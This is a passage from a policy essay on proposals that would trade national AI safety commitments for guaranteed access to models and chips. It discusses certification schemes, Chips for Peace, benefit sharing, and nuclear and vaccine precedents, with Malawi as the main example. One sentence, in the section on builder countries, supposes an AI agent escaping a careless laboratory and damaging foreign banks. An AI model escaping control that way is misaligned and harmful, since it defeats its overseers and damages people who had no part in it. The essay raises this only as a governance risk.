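Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the New Delhi declaration, arguing that its wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the AI industry approved of its agenda. Her argument is strongest for texts that every government must accept. The hosts of the Bridgetown summit did not negotiate their call with all 193 UN member states, so they were free to ask for independent oversight of advanced models. But the call does not bind governments that did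 not sign it, so the United States can ignore it without breaking a promise.

Broad membership has changed the subject of the talks in a way that matters to user countries. The safety institutes have worked mostly on misuse, and the Paris Call has a similar focus. The Bridgetown agenda included response teams and access to computing power, and a UN panel brief released the day before the summit recommended that countries test models in their own languages. These measures are closer to what a nurse in Malawi needs, though nobody has yet paid for them.

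UN members could do some of this without American or Chinese consent. They could agree on Costa Rica's shared terms, draft a standard off-switch clause, or use money from a few donors to set up a response team for several small countries. Oversight of models before release and payment for damage would depend on the two builder countries, because the companies, their records and most of their assets are there.

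A shared form for reporting incidents would be the easiest first step, and governments could have one ready for the New York session in 2027. If hospitals in Kenya and Jamaica reported the same fault on the same form, the developer would find it harder to dismiss either report as an isolated complaint.

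## Proposals to exchange safety commitments for access

The UN's plans for safety rules and computing power are separate, so a government can support one and ignore the other. Several researchers want to link them. A country would accept safety rules and inspection, and in return the countries that build AI would guarantee it AI systems, computing power or a share of the profits. Malawi, for example, might pass a law on large data centres and let inspectors check that officials enforced it, in exchange for a model for its nurses that nobody could switch off without good reason.

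Project Glasswing was a small version of this exchange. Its members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements but had no guarantee that access would last. Pax Silica also offers access in exchange for commitments, though its members promise to protect technology and supply chains, not to test models.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments instead of companies. Participating states would agree on minimum safety standards and write them into their own laws. The organisation would check each state's law and its ability to enforce it, and would certify the states that passed.

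The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the American regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that supervision falls short. In the AI version, certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to make these refusals in order to be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will make it. This requirement would make punishment the default, so a government would need political effort only to avoid imposing it.

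The standards could require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing; the proposal's example is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act later set the threshold for its strictest duties ten times higher. Companies that train such models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips, would need the third kind, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Kazakhstan's planned site at Ekibastuz would be a hundred times that size.

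Malawi has no such site, so certification would require little more than a law and a way of enforcing it. If Malawi had no technical staff, the organisation could monitor companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues propose this service specifically for states that could not afford their own regulator.

The gain for Malawi is less certain. A certificate would probably be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because exporting countries would keep their other reasons for refusing. A builder country could also cut off Malawian users and keep its certificate, as long as it met every safety standard. Under the import rule, a software company in Lilongwe that had built its product on a Chinese open-weight model might be unable to sell it in certified countries if China stayed outside the scheme. The proposal gives the organisation, or a sister body, the task of spreading the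 technology's benefits, but it describes the inspections in much more detail.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focuses more on chips. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This restriction is a stronger incentive for Kazakhstan than for Malawi, which mostly uses models that run on computers abroad.

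### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more explicit exchange, in which member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The title refers to Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology alongside controls on its military use.

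The safety rules would cover only catastrophic risks. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models without them. Countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for other countries. O'Keefe wants recipient states to shape the offer and choose from a list that could include subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. Malawi might choose a model adapted to Chichewa, while Kenya might prefer computing time for its own developers.

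A central organisation would set standards, and its experts or other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and models. The threat is credible because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But a member such as Malawi could not threaten the United States in the same way, because it could not cut off anything the United States needs. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, but does not say what they would be.

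### What countries could share

Neither design explains the benefits in much detail. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives more detail, sorting benefits by the stage at which a country receives them.

A country could receive the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained staff. A group of states could pool computing power, as European states share physics equipment at CERN, or they could pay for developers to use commercial cloud services. Cloud access is easier to adjust as needs change than a shared facility, and easier to withdraw.

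Providing access to finished systems would reach more people sooner. Governments could subsidise this access, or companies could charge less in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month costs at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But some developers were already losing money on their services, and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Export credit is another option, though the US Export-Import Bank approved only about $8 million for AI purchases by low- and middle-income countries between 2020 and September 2023.

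Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government could spend it on clinics instead of computers. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI similarly capped investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Taxing AI profits to pay for foreign aid would depend on voters rather than companies' promises, and only 5 of 31 rich countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

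Dennis and colleagues also consider whether such exchanges are necessary, given that prices are falling and anyone can download good open models. Markets may spread AI without them, but the June order interrupted a service that the market was already providing, so even a country that can afford the market price might want a guarantee of access.

| Design | What a user country promises | What it receives | Protection if a builder country withdraws access |
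|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Safety laws, and inspection of how it enforces them | Trade in AI products and a chance to buy chips | The certificate does not guarantee supply |
| Chips for Peace | Safety laws and help in keeping technology from non-members | A choice of models, computing power, training or cash | Limits on powerful members, not yet designed |
| Benefit-sharing options | Whatever the parties negotiate | Resources, access or money | Dennis and colleagues ask for credible assurances but do not draft them |

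### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known exchange of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

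The IAEA's technical cooperation programme delivers much of the help promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly as training, equipment and expert visits in about 150 countries. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly, which spreads cattle disease, from its main island by releasing sterile males. But the programme's funding target is only about €90 million a year, or €600,000 per country. When the IAEA began a cancer programme in 2022, it said that more than 70% of Africans had no access to radiotherapy, one of the most useful peaceful applications of nuclear technology. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, which bought the reactors from France before it joined the treaty.

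Developing countries have complained for decades about how the IAEA funds its work. Compulsory dues pay for most safeguards, at roughly €150 million a year, while technical cooperation depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Developing countries also object to export restrictions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits sales even to members of the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, giving it access that countries that had kept their commitments were still waiting for. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South feel such programmes have fallen short, and Dennis and colleagues describe the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as increasingly contentious.

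The treaty has done better on safety. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American protection of allies such as Germany and Japan and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of this, but inspections also made it easier for neighbours to trust each other's restraint.

An AI agreement could easily repeat this pattern, with a firm budget for inspections and voluntary contributions for everything else. User countries should therefore ask for a single budget, funded by compulsory dues, that covers both inspections and access. If the dues fell short, both would shrink together, so the builder countries would have their own reason to pay.

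### The vaccine precedent

COVAX, which Gavi (a public-private vaccine alliance), the World Health Organization and others set up in 2020, tests only the access half of such an exchange, because it asked for no safety commitments. It pooled money to buy COVID-19 vaccines from many manufacturers and promised doses to poorer countries, most of which did not make any themselves.

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, reaching one billion in mid-January 2022. About 9% of Africans were fully vaccinated at the end of 2021. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi estimates that these doses prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries, but many people received them after the worst waves.

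Rich governments had reserved most of the early supply before COVAX had enough money to compete. They could support COVAX and still sign their own contracts with the same manufacturers, and many did. COVAX also relied on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute, for much of its early supply. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. The Indian government was protecting its own people in an emergency, as most governments would, and COVAX could not force it to export.

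Rich countries then donated spare doses, often with little notice and close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they would expire too soon. In May 2021, Malawi burned almost 20,000 doses that had arrived through the African Union, not COVAX, with 18 days left before they expired.

Computing power could run short in the same way. If a new model were in great demand, the provider would serve its best customers first, and a poor country's share might arrive once the model was out of date. Unlike a vaccine, a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, and the copy does not expire. An AI version of COVAX should therefore store open-weight models, reserve computing time before a shortage, and buy from suppliers in more than one builder country. Washington's demand that partners choose a side would make it difficult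 to buy from more than one country.

### Assured access can spread dangerous capabilities

Critics fear that the exchange would give powerful systems to people who would misuse them. Dennis and colleagues add that helping new developers compete at the frontier could pressure all of them to cut corners on testing. O'Keefe worries that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. India's use of the Canadian reactor shows that a recipient can use peaceful help for another purpose.

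One reply is to share resources that are hard to misuse. A model that reads X-rays or answers nurses' questions gives little help to a hacker, and few clinics need a model with the hacking skills that worried officials in Washington in June. Countries could use more general models on the provider's own computers, where filters and monitoring stay in place. Cloud companies could check that nobody was using shared computing power to train a dangerous system.

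This reduces the danger but brings back the risk of a cutoff, since a provider that can switch off a country that breaks the rules can also switch off one that keeps them. A good agreement would have to say who decides when access ends. Access could end only after inspectors from several countries find a breach, except that a builder country could act alone in an emergency for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. Access to older models could have stronger protection. The June order left Opus 4.8 available, so a promise never to cut off public services from models more than six months old would have protected an older fallback for the nurses without preventing the American government's order.

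Such a promise could also be cheap. At about $51,000 each, a service like the nurses' in each of 50 countries would cost about $2.6 million a year in total, a small fraction of the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests another route, an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. If the Collaborative held its own copy of a model, any single government would find it harder to end the service. But the Collaborative's host country could still try, and thieves would have one more place to steal the model from.

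### Builder countries have little reason to bind themselves

The United States has the chips and most of the leading AI companies, and its government has said it objects to global governance of AI. That government can already choose who gets access, so a binding promise would seem to limit its power and bring it nothing in return. It has also changed its terms of access quickly. The Carnegie Endowment described a rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, that would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before that date. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is strategically most important, which is also when a user country would most need a promise of access.

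Countries that build AI systems also have something to gain from these exchanges. An agent that escapes from a careless laboratory in one country can damage banks in another, so Americans would benefit from decent safety rules in any country with large data centres. The United States also needs other governments to enforce its export controls, because smugglers can route chips through their countries. It also wants foreign customers to choose American systems over Chinese ones. After June, a guarantee against sudden loss of access would be a good selling point, and a rival could offer it first.

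These reasons support a limited promise better than a general one. No president is likely to accept an outside veto over a decision about national security, and even the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. A notice period would still help, because with 30 days' warning the nurses' ministry could set up an open-weight model and test its answers.

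A builder country's wish for influence can also corrupt the exchange. Dennis and colleagues warn that a builder country could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. User countries would then be making concessions to regain access they used to have. Or a government could come to depend on a cheap foreign service and face new conditions years later. These fears are reasonable, since Washington's draft letter in August tied membership of its coalition to staying out of China's. An agreement could limit the conditions to safety and list them in the text, so that a country would not lose access to models over a vote at the UN.

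### User countries have little to give up

One objection to exchanging safety commitments for access is that many countries have little to offer in return. Malawi was never going to train a frontier model, so its promise not to train a dangerous one is worth almost nothing to the United States or China. The same was true of many countries' promises not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On this view, the exchange is a form of aid with added paperwork.

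Some user countries have useful commitments to offer. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates host, or plan to host, enough computing power that a developer wanting to avoid safety rules might move there. If they agreed to license data centres, they would close that route. Singapore could help trace chips that pass through its port. Trager and colleagues also note that knowledge of how to build frontier systems is spreading, so a promise that does not constrain a country today may do so in ten years, when training is cheaper. Such promises are easier to get before countries have a reason to refuse them.

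Even Malawi could offer a few things of value. It could report incidents on a shared form, let testers use its nurses' questions (without patients' names) to find errors in Chichewa, and help police trace people who misuse AI from its territory. Developers would learn about faults they cannot find in California. But I would not expect Malawi to get much computing power in return.

The main weakness of exchanging safety commitments for access is that the poorest countries have little to offer. If access depended on such exchanges, Kazakhstan would get chips and Malawi would get a training course. The proposed UN fund would suit Malawi better in principle because it would pay according to need, but it depends on donors, as COVAX did. A combined agreement might work if the countries with something to trade insisted on a minimum for all members, such as a tested model for health services and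 30 days' notice before any cutoff. Kazakhstan would have some reason to ask for this, since it might lose its bargaining power once the data centre was built and its chips began to age.
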